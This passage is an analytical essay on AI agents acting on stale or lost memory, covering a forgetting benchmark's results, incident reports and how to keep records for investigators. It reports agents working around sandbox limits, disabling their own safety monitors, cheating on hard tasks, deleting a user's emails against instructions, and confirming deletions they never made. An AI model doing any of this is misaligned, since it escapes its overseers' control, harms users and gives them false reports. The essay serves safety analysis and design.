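OpenAI reported that a model built for very long tasks had repeatedly worked around security limits during internal use. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember better produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, accepts that the training may have helped but doubts that the model had forgotten it wasn't supposed to escape its sandbox. He thinks its goals were overriding its instructions. Replaying the steps where the model broke a limit, with the instruction repeated just beforehand, would help settle this, since a model that still broke the limit couldn't have forgotten it. OpenAI's report doesn't describe such a test.

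If the operations agent relied on a stale permission, training it to follow instructions more strictly could make things worse, because the permission was an instruction too. Monitoring may not help much either. OpenAI's new monitor reviews a model's whole course of action for signs that it is bypassing a constraint, but a monitor with access only to the current session would have the recorded permission but not the conversation that limited it.

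Keeping permissions out of the agent's memory is safer. The deployment system could refuse any untested release unless an engineer had registered an exception for that release. The old note then couldn't let an untested release through, however the model interpreted it.

### Reported incidents of 2026

No developer appears to have publicly traced an incident in 2026 to a stale memory. The most relevant catalogue is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It has 44 cases, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. But METR collected cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and graded them for overreach and deception, so an accidental deployment to an old host wouldn't qualify.

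Developers have attributed the year's best-known incidents to causes other than stale memory, or have not explained them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both developers mostly blamed the incidents on small operational errors that gave agents online access, and on tasks so hard that they led agents to cheat. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why two agents disabled or weakened their own monitoring in October.

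The closest cases concern instructions that agents lost. In February, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to a director at Meta. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), a press account rather than a developer's finding, attributes this to compaction, which had removed the director's safety instruction. This is nearly the reverse of the expired permission, because the lost instruction still applied.

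The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that stale memory rarely causes incidents. An engineer who finds a deployment on the wrong host may record a configuration mistake and never check where the agent got the host's name.

### When people ask an agent to forget

People who find a wrong or private record often just tell the agent to correct or delete it. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 long synthetic conversations in which users make 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation has a control version with small talk in place of the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could give that fact in the control version, so a system that never stored the fact gets no credit.

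No system exceeded 70% on forgetting efficacy, the share of questions about the deleted or replaced facts that a system handled correctly after the request. The highest score was 53.6%. These are some of the results:

| Memory | Model | Remembers without a request | Forgets on request | Keeps other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% |
| Full history | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46.0% |
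| LangMem | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% |
| LangMem | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% |
| LightMem | GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% |

The system with the best score deleted nothing. It kept the full history in its context window and tried to follow the request, but often refused to answer unrelated questions as well. LangMem did delete memories, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it also removed facts nobody had mentioned, such as the user's street address.

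Xie and colleagues emphasise that at most 1.5% of requests, or two in 135, passed every test. This is a strict standard, because a system has to withstand five kinds of attempt to extract each fact, such as role play and yes-or-no guesses. It gets credit for resisting an attempt only if the same attempt succeeds in the control version, so even a system that forgot perfectly could fail because one attempt didn't work on the control. The efficacy scores are a better guide, but they are also poor.

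During the conversation, most of the systems could not act on a request to forget something. The plain similarity search stored the request as another message. Since people often name the information they want forgotten, the request could add another copy of that information to memory.

Corrections worked better than deletions. When a user replaced one fact with another, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time with the two stronger models, but the old value usually stayed in the store and could resurface. An engineer should therefore tell the operations agent that the database is on db-5, rather than only asking it to forget db-4. The permission to skip tests has no new value to replace it, but an engineer could supply a rule: "Run the tests before every deployment unless someone grants an exception for that deployment."

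BEMULA tests only requests to forget that are made in conversation. Deleting a record directly from the store should be more reliable, but the same fact may remain in the original messages, an extracted note or a summary. An agent's assurance that it has forgotten something isn't evidence that it has. In the benchmark's conversations, the assistant confirmed each request, but the systems mostly kept the facts.

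### Deleting a record and keeping the evidence

Removing old records can improve an agent's work, but investigators may need those records. If the operations agent deletes the week-five permission after a failed deployment, nobody can replay the decision with the memory the agent relied on, and the skipped tests may look like disobedience.

An agent's memory can also change right after an incident. According to TechBriefly, the OpenClaw agent recognised its error and saved a new rule against bulk email operations without approval. Anyone who examined its memory later would have found a rule that wasn't there when it deleted the emails.

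*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools as evidence that can help explain an incident, and recommends what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. For a memory failure, investigators would need the memory store as it was at the step where the failure occurred and the exact text the model read. AgingBench saves the store at every checkpoint and the result of every model call, which shows that keeping such records is feasible in a test. A deployed agent would also have to save what its tools returned, because a server's reply may change later.

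A system can serve both purposes by keeping every version of each record in an archive that the agent can't alter and giving the agent a separate view of only the current versions. Systems that build such a view for each question already do part of this. The agent reads only the current host, db-5, while an investigator can see when each host was current and which message replaced it.

The agent should search the archive only for questions about the past. If it also searches there for everyday questions, db-1 to db-4 will compete with db-5 again. The archive alone can't show what the agent knew, because a record may have been on file without ever reaching the model. Establishing that also requires the log of what the model read.

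Private information is harder to handle because hiding a medical detail from the agent's current view doesn't delete it, and an archive of everything users have asked to remove would be a tempting target for thieves. Xie and colleagues point out that agents with tools can also leave such details in logs, caches and outside services, which BEMULA doesn't check. A reasonable compromise is to erase the content everywhere and keep a dated entry showing that someone deleted a record. Investigators could no longer replay decisions that depended on the deleted content, but they would know that something was missing.

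I think the archive is clearly worth keeping for host names, schedules and permissions. A request to delete personal details should usually take priority over a possible future investigation.

### How often deployed agents fail

None of these controlled benchmarks measures how often deployed agents fail because of stale memory. AgingBench gives a value 24 versions over 50 sessions, while the operations agent's database has had five hosts in three months. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their results still need to be compared with records from deployed agents. That failure rate will vary with how fast facts change and how often the agent checks a source instead of its notes.

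A team can estimate how often its own agent remembers the wrong host. Before each deployment, software could compare the host in the agent's memory with the one in the configuration file and count the mismatches. If 300 independent checks found none, the team could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 clean checks only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But mismatches are most likely just after the host changes, so 300 checks from a period without changes would reveal very little about that risk.

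The team could also put test questions to a copy of the agent and its memory, since questions to the live agent might end up in its notes and affect later work.
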